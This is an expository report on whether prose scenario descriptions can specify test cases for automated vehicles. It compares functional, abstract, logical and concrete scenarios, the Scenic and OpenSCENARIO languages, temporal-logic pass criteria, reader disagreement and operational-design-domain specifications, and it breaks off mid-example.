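# Whether natural-language scenario descriptions can specify test cases for safety-critical AI systems

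## What a test scenario must specify and the languages used to write it

Scenario-based testing checks a safety-critical AI system by putting it in chosen situations and observing what it does. It is mainly used for automated vehicles. Driving such a vehicle for enough ordinary kilometres to prove it safe would cost too much. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes using scenarios instead, with situations that are deliberately chosen, varied, and documented by origin. These situations must be written down, either in ordinary prose or in a scenario language, which is a formal language with fixed syntax and meaning.

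How fully prose can specify a test matters because most people who specify tests start with prose. Safety engineers describe hazards in sentences, regulators write test requirements the same way, and developers now ask language models to turn sentences into runnable files. A simulator cannot run a sentence directly because it needs a road, a position and speed for every vehicle, and a rule for what each vehicle does next. This raises two questions, which may have different answers. The first is whether one description specifies exactly one test (specification completeness). The second is whether a set of descriptions includes the situations that matter for safety (coverage).

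### The parts of a test case

In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings, the road users and the relations among them, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time. They define a test case as a scenario plus pass-fail criteria. The International Organization for Standardization defines a test case more broadly in ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), as inputs, steps, test platforms and expected results developed for a particular test objective.

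A driving test scenario must specify seven things: the place, the initial states of all vehicles, the behaviour of the other road users, the triggers that start each action, the environment, the end condition and the pass criterion. *Cut-in*, an official example from ASAM, the standards association that publishes the OpenSCENARIO languages, covers most of them. The place is a straight two-lane highway. The ego vehicle, which the system under test drives, starts in the right lane at 100 km/h. A second vehicle starts 84 m ahead of it in the same lane at the same speed, and a third starts 100 m behind it in the left lane at 110 km/h. When the third vehicle is 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, it moves into the ego vehicle's lane along a prescribed path.

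Even when a scenario specifies every number, the course of the test depends partly on the system under test. Here, the faster car has to gain 120 m on the ego vehicle to trigger the cut-in. If the ego vehicle keeps to 100 km/h, the faster car gains on it at 10 km/h, or about 2.8 m/s, so the cut-in begins about 43 seconds into the run. The cut-in comes sooner if the system under test slows down, and never comes if it speeds up to 110 km/h.

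ASAM's account of the example includes no pass criterion, and a run without one is a demonstration rather than a test. Menzel and colleagues cite ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which requires a test case to list the expected behaviour "including acceptable variations". The vocabulary standard ISO 34501, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives a simple illustration in which a pedestrian steps into the road and the ego vehicle should brake to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has safely finished crossing.

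A scenario is one course of events. Testers choose scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to operate, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic.

### Four levels of abstraction

Menzel and colleagues found that the stages of the ISO 26262 development process place contradictory demands on scenarios. Human experts carry out the hazard analysis, so they must be able to write scenarios in natural language. The engineers who derive technical requirements need ranges of measurable quantities in a formal notation. Testers need a single value for each quantity so that the test is repeatable. Menzel and colleagues therefore defined three levels of scenario and converted scenarios from one level to the next.

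A functional scenario describes the road users and their relations in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with named parameters that have ranges, and may add probability distributions or conditions linking parameters. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value. In one example, a car follows a truck round a motorway curve. At the logical level, the curve becomes a radius, each lane gets a width, and "follows" becomes an inequality requiring the truck's position along the lane to be greater than the car's.

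They wanted the functional level to use an agreed vocabulary with distinct terms, not free prose. In *Road Vehicles*, ISO is now drafting a controlled natural language for scenarios, which is close to that idea. Practice has been looser. ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, part of the OpenSCENARIO DSL standard, defines a functional scenario as a "non-formal" description that is not machine-readable, and adds that converting one often depends on the user's experience or subjective interpretation.

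The fourth level, the abstract scenario, came later and sits between functional and logical. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) dates the first definition to 2021. FAME's *Abstract scenario* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy, defines it as a formalized, declarative description derived from a functional scenario, and attributes this definition to ISO 34501. "Declarative" means the author lists what must be true of the scenario and leaves open how to bring it about.

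The sentence "a car cuts in closely ahead of the ego vehicle in the rain" might pass through the levels like this:

| Level | The cut-in | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | "A car cuts in closely ahead of the ego vehicle in the rain." | What the words mean, and everything they leave out |
| Abstract | On any road with at least two lanes in the same direction, another vehicle starts in the lane beside the ego vehicle and later enters the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it, with a gap of at most 25 m. Rain falls throughout. | Map, speeds, exact gap, timing, amount of rain |
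| Logical | On a given map: ego speed 80–120 km/h; other car 5–20 km/h faster; gap at the start of the lane change 5–25 m; lane change lasting 2–5 s; rain 1–10 mm/h. | One value from each range |
| Concrete | Ego speed 100 km/h; other car 110 km/h; gap 20 m; lane change 3 s; rain 5 mm/h. | How the system under test reacts |

The English sentence does not determine these numbers, and another engineer could defend quite different ones. Under ASAM's definition, one scenario is a concretization of another if the runs it permits are a subset of the runs the other permits. A program can check this relation among the lower three rows, but not between the first row and the second, because there is no agreed set of runs that the English sentence permits.

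The term "concrete scenario" also has two senses. In the strict sense, Neurohr and colleagues define it as a function $C: T \to \mathcal{S}$, which assigns a scene to every moment. Such a scenario exists only after a run or when somebody has prescribed every trajectory. Without prescribing every trajectory, a tester can write only an *attribute-level* concrete scenario before the run. This fixes the starting conditions, but it yields a unique run only once all the models (the physics, the other drivers and the system under test) are fixed as well. The last row of the table is an attribute-level concrete scenario.

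Sources partly disagree about whether an abstract scenario can be converted into a finite set of logical ones. ASAM considers it impossible because the possible locations and speeds on any map are endless. Neurohr and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous time by comparing sizes of infinity, but the argument fails for discrete time, and they judge the two levels equally expressive for practical purposes. More usefully, they construct a case in which an abstract formula of constant size covers $2^n$ different scenarios of length $n$, while any logical scenario covering the same set must grow exponentially with $n$.

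### The cut-in in three languages

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language that Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, designed for testing and training systems such as automated cars. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the agents in them. Leaving out the lines that pick two neighbouring lanes from the map, a cut-in might look like this:

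```
param map = localPath('highway.xodr')
param weather = 'HardRainNoon'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

behavior CutIn(trigger):
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=20) until (distance from self to ego) < trigger
    do LaneChangeBehavior(laneSectionToSwitch=egoLane, target_speed=20)
    do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=20)

ego = new Car on egoLane
other = new Car offset by (-3.5, Range(30, 50)), with behavior CutIn(Range(10, 25))

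require other in leftLane
require eventually other in egoLane
terminate after 20 seconds
```

The first three lines name a road map, choose a weather preset and load the library for CARLA, a driving simulator. The `behavior` block scripts the other car, which follows its lane at 20 m/s until the ego vehicle comes within the trigger distance, then changes into the ego vehicle's lane and drives on. The `ego` line places the ego vehicle at a random point on its lane and gives it no script, because the system under test is supposed to drive it. The next line places the other car 3.5 m to the left of the ego vehicle and 30 to 50 m ahead, and draws the trigger distance at random between 10 and 25 m. The first `require` rejects starting layouts in which the other car is not in the left lane. The second rejects runs in which the other car never enters the ego vehicle's lane, and the last line ends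 the run.

The English sentence fits both this program, in which the ego vehicle catches up with a slower car, and ASAM's example, in which a faster car overtakes.

Under the rules in Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios*, Scenic rejects a run that violates a requirement and samples a new one. So `require` filters scenarios, and a rejected run does not count as a failed test. If a scenario requires the cut-in to happen, Scenic discards the runs in which a cautious system never gets close enough to trigger it and keeps only those in which the system drove faster.

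OpenSCENARIO XML works at the concrete end. A file consists of actions and the conditions that trigger them. The essential elements of ASAM's cut-in, with rain added and a standard lane change in place of the prescribed path, would be roughly:

```
<Precipitation precipitationType="rain" precipitationIntensity="5"/>

<LaneChangeAction>
  <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal" dynamicsDimension="time" value="3"/>
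  <LaneChangeTarget><RelativeTargetLane entityRef="Ego" value="0"/></LaneChangeTarget>
</LaneChangeAction>

<DistanceCondition value="1" rule="lessThan" freespace="false">
  <Position><RelativeLanePosition entityRef="Ego" dLane="1" ds="20"/></Position>
</DistanceCondition>
```

The first element sets rain at 5 mm/h. Inside the action, one line makes the lane change a smooth curve lasting 3 seconds, and the next sets the target as the ego vehicle's own lane, written as zero lanes away from it. The condition triggers the action when the other car is within 1 m of a point one lane over from the ego vehicle and 20 m ahead of it. A full file also has elements that specify which vehicle acts and in what order. According to ASAM (2026), the language is primarily used for predictable, highly precise scenarios, which testers may combine with an external test specification. That specification can include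 a pass criterion.

OpenSCENARIO DSL is a separate standard, a programming language that ASAM intends for testing on a large scale. Its authors can write concrete and logical scenarios in it, but its particular strength is the abstract level:

```
scenario sut.close_cut_in_in_rain:
    r: road with:
        keep(it.min_lanes >= 2)
    other: vehicle
    do parallel():
        cut_in() with:
            keep(road == r)
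            keep(car1 == other)
            keep(gap <= 25m)
        rain()
```

The opening line names the scenario and attaches it to the system under test. The next two declare a road and use `keep` to require at least two lanes, so any map with such a road can be used. `other` is a vehicle of any kind. `do parallel` runs a cut-in and rain at the same time, both of which the author must have defined elsewhere. The three `keep` lines inside the cut-in tie it to that road and that vehicle and cap the gap at 25 m. None of these lines specifies a speed or a moment in time.

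ASAM's own cut-in example, on which this fragment is modelled, shows how easily prose and code can disagree. The code requires two or more lanes and a cut-in with `side == right`, but the English explanation beneath it describes "more than two lanes" and a cut-in from the left. Perhaps `side` refers to the direction in which the car moves, which would resolve the second discrepancy but not the first. Anyone can check that the code allows a road with exactly two lanes, which the explanation excludes.

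### How a scenario language gets its meaning

Four things give these fragments a definite meaning. The first is a grammar, which lets a parser reject a malformed file. ISO 34505 requires the format to have a definition of its syntax and semantics that testers can check a scenario against.

In Scenic, an object's type supplies details that the program omits. The program `ego = new Car` followed by `new Car` contains no positions, yet it produces two cars on a road, each facing along it. According to Scenic's documentation, the default values of the class `Car` include a uniformly random point on the road for the position and the direction of traffic at that point for the heading. Readers of prose also fill gaps with defaults, but each reader has their own, while Scenic's are in a file that anyone can open. The documentation also distinguishes between phrases that a casual reader would treat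 as equivalent, such as "3 m left of the taxi" and "one lane left of the taxi", which are different places whenever the taxi is not parallel to its lane.

Constraints, written with `keep` or `require`, narrow the values that the types allow. They also guard against contradictions. ASAM points out that a speed of 5 km/h held for 2 seconds determines the distance travelled (just under 3 m), so an author who sets all three independently can easily specify an impossible scenario. ASAM's example of a logical scenario, a list of independent ranges, may contain such combinations.

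Finally, a tool must choose values for everything the scenario leaves open. This is easy for a logical scenario. According to Neurohr and colleagues, drawing thousands of parameter sets takes seconds. Abstract scenarios are harder. Scenic draws values at random and rejects those that violate the requirements, with no guarantee of finding an acceptable set. Other tools translate the constraints for a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all of them, but for some logics no algorithm can always determine whether such values exist. The DSL standard leaves the method to tool vendors, so two compliant tools may well produce different runs from the same file.

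Writing a description in a formal language does not by itself make it a single test. An abstract scenario in flawless domain-specific language (DSL) code can permit infinitely many runs. The formal version does define which runs are permitted, so two people who disagree about a particular run can check whether it is one of them.

### Writing the pass criterion as a formula

A pass criterion usually concerns quantities that change over time, such as a gap that must not shrink too far. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such criteria. An STL formula compares measured signals with fixed numbers and uses time operators to specify when those comparisons must hold. The operator $\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}$ means "at every moment from 0 to 20 seconds", and $\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}$ means "at some moment" in that interval.

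For the cut-in, let $d(t)$ be the gap in metres from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the other car's rear bumper, and let $y(t)$ be the sideways distance from the other car's centre to the middle of the ego vehicle's lane. If the lane is 3.5 m wide, the other car's centre is inside it when $y < 1.75$. A simple criterion is that whenever the other car is in the lane, the gap exceeds 2 m:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,\big(y < 1.75 \;\rightarrow\; d > 2\big)$$

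A program can evaluate this on a recorded run and return true or false. It can also return a number, the robustness, which measures how far the run was from changing the verdict. The rules are mechanical. A comparison scores its margin, so $d > 2$ scores $d - 2$. "A implies B" means "not A, or B", and "or" takes the larger of two scores. "At every moment" takes the smallest score over the interval. Together:

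$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20}\; \max\big(y(t) - 1.75,\; d(t) - 2\big)$$

Suppose the test requires a gap of at least 2 m, and the other car cuts in and the gap shrinks to 3.5 m before the ego vehicle has braked enough. The test passes with a score of 1.5, the margin above the minimum. If the gap shrinks to 1.2 m, the test fails with a score of −0.8. Both scores are in metres, but a formula that mixes metres with seconds needs some scaling before its scores mean much.

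Besides using the number to judge a test, a tester can search for parameter values that lower it. Fremont and colleagues connect Scenic to VerifAI, a tool that takes its criteria in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and uses feedback from earlier simulations to steer later ones towards violations.

However, the formula is also satisfied when no cut-in occurs. If the other car stays 3.5 m to the side for the whole run, $y - 1.75$ is always 1.75, so the score cannot fall below 1.75, and the run passes by a wider margin than the one in which the other car cut in and the ego vehicle coped with it. A tester therefore needs a second formula, $\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(y < 1.75 \wedge 0 < d \le 25)$, to establish that a close cut-in occurred. The line `require eventually other in egoLane` in the Scenic program checks for the lane change but not for the gap.

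## What a prose description leaves open

A scenario description can be treated as the set of all concrete scenarios that fit it. In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent this set with a function $I$, which returns 1 for a concrete scenario that fits the description and 0 for any other. In a formal language, the semantics define $I$. For English descriptions, which their tool turns into simulations, Rong and colleagues assume that such a function exists. This assumption can fail because, according to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), an English statement does not always correspond to a single formal concept.

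Even when everyone agrees on which runs fit a description, those runs may differ so much that they amount to different tests. A large set of runs is not a problem in itself, because many details never affect the verdict. A description is complete for a single test if the system under test gets the same verdict in every run that fits. The colour of the other car is irrelevant to a system that detects vehicles by radar, but it may change the verdict for one that relies on cameras. Completeness therefore depends on the system as well as the wording, and the person who writes the description may be unable to judge it in advance.

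### Vagueness, ambiguity, omission and hidden causes

In the sentence "a car cuts in closely ahead of the ego vehicle in the rain", the word "closely" is vague. On a motorway, 5 m is close and 200 m is not, but no exact distance separates the two.

An ambiguous sentence has several readings, each of which may be exact. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate sentences about a panel of coloured lights into linear temporal logic (LTL), which resembles STL but works with true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities. The researchers used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is on now or later, but some students reasonably wrote a formula in which the light is off and then comes on. "The ego vehicle will brake" is ambiguous in the same way if the vehicle is already braking when the other car cuts in.

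A prose description that includes numbers can still be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) examines the requirements for a dialysis machine. One requirement sets a threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for flows of "200 to 400 mL/min", without specifying which applies at exactly 200 mL/min.

The cut-in sentence also omits both speeds. Which details count as omissions depends on the tool that will run the scenario. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a method for turning crash narratives into runs in the MetaDrive simulator. Each scenario needs a target speed for each vehicle, the starting gap lengthwise and sideways, a type of map, and a type of movement, such as braking suddenly, or accelerating and then braking abruptly. A language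 model produces the scenario from the narrative, so it has to supply any of these details that the narrative lacks.

Writers can easily leave causes out of a scenario description without noticing. "The ego vehicle slows down as another car moves into its lane" can be read in two ways. The ego vehicle may be slowing because of the cut-in, in which case slowing is the behaviour under test. Or the other driver may be moving over because the ego vehicle has slowed and opened a gap, in which case slowing is the trigger. A recording of one run can fit both readings, but the difference matters when the system under test does not slow down. Under the first reading, the other car cuts in anyway and the system may fail. Under the second, the other car stays in its lane and nothing has been tested. A writer who notices the ambiguity can resolve it in prose. In a sample description from Rong and colleagues,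 the other vehicle starts braking when it and the ego vehicle are each at a stated distance from the point where their paths conflict.

Writers often notice gaps in a scenario only when they formalize it. Ryser and Glinz (1999) base a method on this in *A Practical Approach to Validating and Testing Software Systems Using Scenarios*. Testers redraw each narrative as a statechart, a diagram of states and transitions, and anything they cannot draw is a defect in the text. In their cash-machine example, the step "the system checks the card's validity" turns out to have three outcomes, and in one of them the machine keeps the card. Testers still have to add preconditions and data values before they can derive a test.

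Official safety documents have the same problem. In *Domain-Specific Scenarios for Refinement-based Methods*, Snook, Hoang and colleagues formalized a scenario from a European train control specification. In one step, a train "moves to" the next section of track. A train can straddle two sections, so the formal version needed separate events for entering the new section and leaving the old one. The text also omitted the position report, which the trackside system needs to detect that the train has moved.

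### The cut-in in numbers

How much difference can omitted values make? Suppose the cutting-in car keeps a constant speed, and the ego vehicle, which is faster by $\Delta v$, brakes at once and evenly. Seen from the other car, the ego vehicle approaches at $\Delta v$ and has to lose all of that speed within the gap $g$. Braking at a rate $a$ takes a distance of $\Delta v^2/(2a)$, so the smallest deceleration that avoids contact is

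$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2g}$$

No real system brakes instantly. If braking starts half a second late, the gap has already shrunk by $0.5\,\Delta v$ metres, and the last column includes this reduction.

| Speed difference | Gap | Deceleration needed | Needed if braking starts 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 1.25 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 3 m | 4.2 m/s² | 25 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
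| 10 m/s | 3 m | 16.7 m/s² | Collision before braking starts |

Gentle braking avoids a collision when the speed difference is 5 m/s and the gap is 10 m. When the difference is 10 m/s and the gap is 3 m, no car could brake hard enough, because ordinary tyres allow a deceleration of only roughly 8 to 10 m/s² on dry asphalt, and less in the rain. All four cases fit the sentence. Passing the easiest is weak evidence that the system is safe. Even a perfect driver who stayed in the lane would crash in the hardest, so failing it is no evidence that the system is unsafe. ASAM's example also fits the sentence, but in it the other car is faster and the ego vehicle need not brake at all.

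A description that includes one number can still leave the required braking unspecified. Rong and colleagues give the example of a cut-in with a particular time-to-collision, which is the gap divided by the speed difference. Substituting this into the formula gives a required deceleration of $a = \Delta v / (2 \cdot \mathrm{TTC})$. At a time-to-collision of 1 second, the ego vehicle must brake at 2.5 m/s² if the speed difference is 5 m/s, and at 5 m/s² if the difference is 10 m/s.

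### What a tester can prove about a defined set

Neurohr and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, give a mathematical account of the formal levels and leave prose out of it. They define a logical scenario as a function

$$L_\Phi : X \to \mathcal{C}$$

Here $X$ is the space of parameter values, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of all concrete scenarios, and $\Phi$ stands for fixed models of how the vehicles behave. Put in a speed difference and a gap, and one run comes out. An abstract scenario is a list of formulas, $A = (\lambda, \omega_1, \dots, \omega_n)$. The formula $\lambda$ states what must happen, and the formulas $\omega_1$ to $\omega_n$ make up a world model, which states how the road users can behave. The scenario permits exactly the runs that satisfy all of them:

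$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \mathcal{C}(\lambda \wedge \omega_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \omega_n)$$

Once this set is defined, a tester can prove whether a recorded run belongs to it. If the logic is simple enough for a solver, the tester can also prove, before running a simulation, that a scenario is impossible because $\mathcal{C}(A)$ is empty, or that two requirements contradict each other. For the cut-in, the constraint $\Delta v^2 \le 2 a_{\max}\, g$ guarantees that no permitted run requires harder braking than $a_{\max}$, under the assumptions of the calculation above. Someone must replace "closely" with a number before any of these proofs can begin.

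Drawing runs from a logical scenario is easy, but checking a recorded run against it means finding parameter values that would have produced that run. Neurohr and colleagues warn that this can be as hard as solving a non-linear partial differential equation when the models are unknown. Abstract scenarios, the other formal level, are better suited to checking, but they do not list what they leave open, which is everything in the world model that the formula does not fix.

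Neurohr and colleagues illustrate this with a tractor on a country road. Several cars are stuck behind it, others are coming the other way, and at the end the cars that were stuck are in front. The scenario constrains the beginning and the end and says nothing about the middle. With $n$ cars behind the tractor and $m$ oncoming, the number of distinct manoeuvre sequences is at least

$$(n!)^2 \binom{m+n}{n}$$

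which is 360 for three cars and two oncoming. The formula also limits the tractor's speed to at most 40 km/h, and as they point out, a tractor that stands still or reverses satisfies that limit. Hardly anyone who read "a slow tractor" would picture it reversing. Here the prose reader's common sense excludes runs that the formal author forgot to exclude.

### How often readers disagree

Common sense is less reliable when the sentence is a requirement. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) showed twelve conditional sentences to 104 people who work with software requirements. Most had the form "if A, then B", some with "when", "while" or "after" instead of "if". For each sentence, participants said what happens if A does not occur. In 51% of the answers, they said the sentence did not define this, and in 46.9% they said B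 does not occur either.

In a driving test, the requirement "if another car cuts in, the ego vehicle shall brake" leaves open whether the vehicle may also brake for no reason. A tester who thinks the requirement forbids this will add a test with an empty road, which other testers would see no need for.

The participants also disagreed about timing. For one sentence with "when", 34 thought that B happens at the same time as A, 43 immediately afterwards and 19 at some later point. They largely agreed about "while". Even on sentences about an automatic car door, which everybody could picture, they split 54.3% to 45% over the missing condition. Most participants worked in Germany and were not native speakers of English. Native speakers might agree more, but many real requirements are read by people like these participants.

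When people translate a sentence into a formula, it is hard to tell whether they read the sentence differently or made a mistake in the logic. Greenman and colleagues judged 47% of the translations from a university class to be wrong, 28% of those from 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 47% of those from a later group of 11 students. Only 18 of the class's answers were reasonable alternative readings. The most common error was leaving out "always" ($\mathbf{G}$). In the cut-in criterion, this error would make every run pass, because the formula would apply only to the first instant, when the other car is still in its own lane.

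Discussion can resolve much of the disagreement. *Expressing High-Level Scientific Claims with Formal Semantics* reports on four formalizations of each of 25 scientific claims.

In this 2021 paper, at least one of the four experts marked 38% of the formalizations as mistaken, and after a joint meeting all four agreed on 84%. Language models are also inconsistent. Hall and Eiers had one formalize 64 dialysis requirements five times each, and for 12 of the requirements it produced formulas that were not equivalent.

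### Leaving things out on purpose

A test author may want to leave some values open. A description that fixes every value yields one test, and the system may fail at a speed the author did not choose. If the author leaves out the speeds and the gap, a search program can vary them and look for failures. Prose also lets an author state the purpose of the test directly, as in "a cut-in that the ego vehicle can survive only by braking hard". In the formula, that might mean a required deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s². The speed differences and gaps that meet this condition form a curved band, which a list of independent ranges cannot describe.

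The search works only if somebody has identified what is free to vary and varies it deliberately. If a language model chooses the missing values, they may never vary much. Hall and Eiers argue that such a model resolves ambiguous text by using the most common reading in its training data. A solver may also produce little variety, because it only has to find one set of values that satisfies the constraints, and nothing requires the next set to be much different.

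Random sampling is better but wasteful. Suppose a tester draws the speed difference evenly between 0 and 10 m/s and the gap evenly between 3 and 25 m. By the formula above, about 57% of the draws need a deceleration of no more than 1.25 m/s². Only about 8% fall in the band between 4 and 8 m/s², and another 2% need more than 8. A tester who knows that these two quantities matter can aim for the band, but the sentence alone does not list which quantities matter.

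*AgentDrive* (2026) describes a way to keep that list while using prose. Its method first samples a value for each of several fixed dimensions of a scenario. It then writes the combination in English, with numerical hints such as a minimum time-to-collision, and a language model turns the text into a structured file. The prose can be loose because the method has already recorded what varied. Rong and colleagues get a similar result by writing named variables into their English sentences and assigning the values later.

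### Precise formulas with the wrong meaning

A formal language fixes what a description means, but that meaning may not be what the author intended. For example, the logical version of the cut-in in the previous section is precise and machine-readable, but it makes the other car 5 to 20 km/h faster than the ego vehicle. If both hold their speeds, the gap between them grows, so even a vehicle with no brakes would pass every test drawn from those ranges.

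Language models make subtler errors of this kind. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. About three-quarters of the formulas were correct. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong formula stated that the override is permitted if neither condition holds. This omits the prohibition, so a system that permits the override when one of the conditions holds still satisfies the formula. Similarly, half of Fischbach and colleagues' participants saw no prohibition in "if A, then B".

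Unstated timing causes similar trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study that includes aerospace requirements, found that the most common failures came from ambiguity or missing context, where the text did not specify when an action should happen. The models tended to default to "eventually". In the cut-in scenario, a vehicle that brakes after the collision still satisfies "the ego vehicle eventually brakes".

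A solver cannot catch these errors by checking the requirements for consistency. Hall and Eiers corrupted each of their 64 requirements in turn, and all 64 corrupted sets remained consistent. One original required the machine to disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C, and the corrupted version required the opposite. Comparison with the original formulas exposed 63 of the defects, but a tester formalizing a text for the first time has no correct formula to compare with.

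People also can't be relied on to notice what a description leaves open. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, whether given STL specifications would guarantee a win in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They did well when a specification guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right when it allowed a loss. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but rewriting the formulas as structured English made no significant difference. So the difficulty is more in working out everything that a set of constraints allows than in reading the symbols.

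The other limit is vocabulary, since a formal scenario can state only what its language, or the model behind it, has terms for. Snook and colleagues wrote their railway scenarios with a short list of nouns, adjectives and verbs, and they altered one step of the official scenario because their model could not represent a particular permission to enter track that was not free. Hall and Eiers had to approximate "the blood pump stops and remains stopped", because their formulas describe only the machine's current state. The one corrupted requirement they failed to detect was indistinguishable from the original in their 85 variables.

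Rong and colleagues argue that it takes a lot of work to keep extending scenario languages to meet the demands of real traffic. But their own representation moves each vehicle along a fixed path with no sideways deviation, so it cannot express a car that drifts within its lane. A tester can write "a tired driver drifts towards the ego vehicle" in English. The simulator cannot run this until somebody extends the model, but the sentence records what is missing. If the tester keeps only the formal file, later checks will compare each run with that file and will not reveal that the drifting car was left out.

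## Operational-domain specifications and the test scenarios in regulations

Approvals and safety ratings depend on official test documents, so these documents show what practitioners accept as a specification. If two test laboratories read a paragraph differently, the same car may pass in one and fail in the other, so the drafters have good reason to be more precise than ordinary prose. Standards bodies have written formats for stating where a system may operate, and regulators and rating organizations have written requirements and test procedures for what it must do there. Almost all of these documents combine sentences with numbers, but they differ considerably in who must supply the numbers.

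### How an ODD specification works

An ODD specification starts from a taxonomy, a fixed tree of defined attributes. PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2020, has three main branches. Scenery includes road types, lanes, junctions, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, fog, dust, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the ego vehicle, including its speed. ISO 34503, from 2023, keeps these branches and adds requirements for the format of a written ODD. Papers such as *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) still cite these editions.

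The taxonomy makes everyday words less vague. PAS 1883 defines rain as light up to 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy up to 50 mm/h, with two more classes above that. The 5 mm/h rain in the concrete cut-in is therefore moderate, while the range of 1 to 10 mm/h in the logical version extends from light to heavy.

The author uses the taxonomy to list the values that the ODD includes and excludes, and adds conditions that link attributes. The author also needs a rule for attributes that the list does not mention, which the usual definitions of an ODD do not supply. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces these definitions to a US definition of 2016, which names road types, speed range and environmental conditions after the words "including but not limited to". An open-ended list is sensible in a definition, but in the specification of a particular system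 it leaves the reader unsure whether the ODD includes an unlisted attribute.

Here is a small ODD in prose: "The system drives on motorways by day, at up to 100 km/h, in dry weather or light rain, but not through roadworks." A structured version, in a simplified notation, might be:

```
default: exclude whatever is not listed

scenery
  include  road type: motorway
  exclude  slip roads, toll plazas, roadworks
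environment
  include  rainfall: 0 to 2.5 mm/h
  include  daylight: at least 2,000 lux
dynamic elements
  include  ego speed: 0 to 100 km/h
  include  other vehicles: cars, vans, lorries, buses, motorcycles
condition
  if rainfall > 0 then ego speed <= 80 km/h
```

A program can now decide whether a concrete scenario lies inside the ODD. The cut-in at 100 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h lies outside it. The same cut-in in rain of 2 mm/h is also outside because of the last line, although the prose version would have allowed it. Neither version mentions fog. A reader of the prose has to decide whether foggy weather counts as "dry", whereas the structured version excludes fog by default. If it included unlisted conditions by default, fog would be inside the ODD and the manufacturer would have to show that the system can handle it.

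Excluding everything unlisted works well for conditions that the system can check before it takes over the driving, but badly for sudden events. Animals are not on the list, so a vehicle leaves its ODD when a deer runs onto the motorway, and a manufacturer could argue that no test needs a deer. The experts who drafted the UN's 2026 rules had a similar argument, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), part of an online index of UN vehicle rules. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users", and some others asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question, noting that an annex already describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

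ASAM set out OpenODD as a concept in 2021. It is meant to be a machine-readable format that lets different tools exchange an ODD and compare it with scenarios or with conditions measured on the road. A tree of attributes may not be enough for that. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the classification tree method, which car makers use extensively to cover a system's input space, and argues that ODDs are too complex for tree-like structures. The small example already needed a condition linking rain in one branch to speed in another.

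Even a well-written ODD specification is not a set of tests. The block above permits a motorway with two cars on it, but specifies no cut-in and no pass criterion. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), which draws on work at the self-driving truck company Torc, starts from the observation that an ODD describes where a system may drive but not what it must be shown to do there. The paper adds a list of 21 behavioural competencies for motorways, cities and freight hubs. Combining each competency with the ODD's parameters gives a family of scenarios.

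The competencies are short pieces of prose. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) turns "Detect the cut-in vehicle and avoid the collision with it" into a scenario with two parameters, the distance and the relative speed when the other car starts to cut in. These are the same two quantities that determined the required braking in the previous section. The traffic-light scenario needs only one parameter, the time the vehicle would take to reach the stop line. The two cut-in parameters determine the scenario uniquely only because the paper's model fixes how the other car moves. The sentence would also fit a car that cuts in and then brakes.

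### Structured English for readers and machines

Regulators and safety managers may not want to read code, so researchers at the University of Warwick developed two-level languages. Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings presented one for scenarios in 2020, and a Warwick team presented one for ODDs in 2021. The upper level is structured natural language, meaning English sentences with a fixed pattern and vocabulary. The lower level is a formal notation with the detail engineers need for simulation.

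A cut-in in this manner might look as follows. The syntax is simplified.

```
Level 1
  Ego drives in the right lane of a motorway.
  Vehicle V1 drives in the left lane, ahead of Ego and slower than Ego.
  V1 changes lane to the right and cuts in ahead of Ego.
  Rainfall is moderate.
```

Level 2
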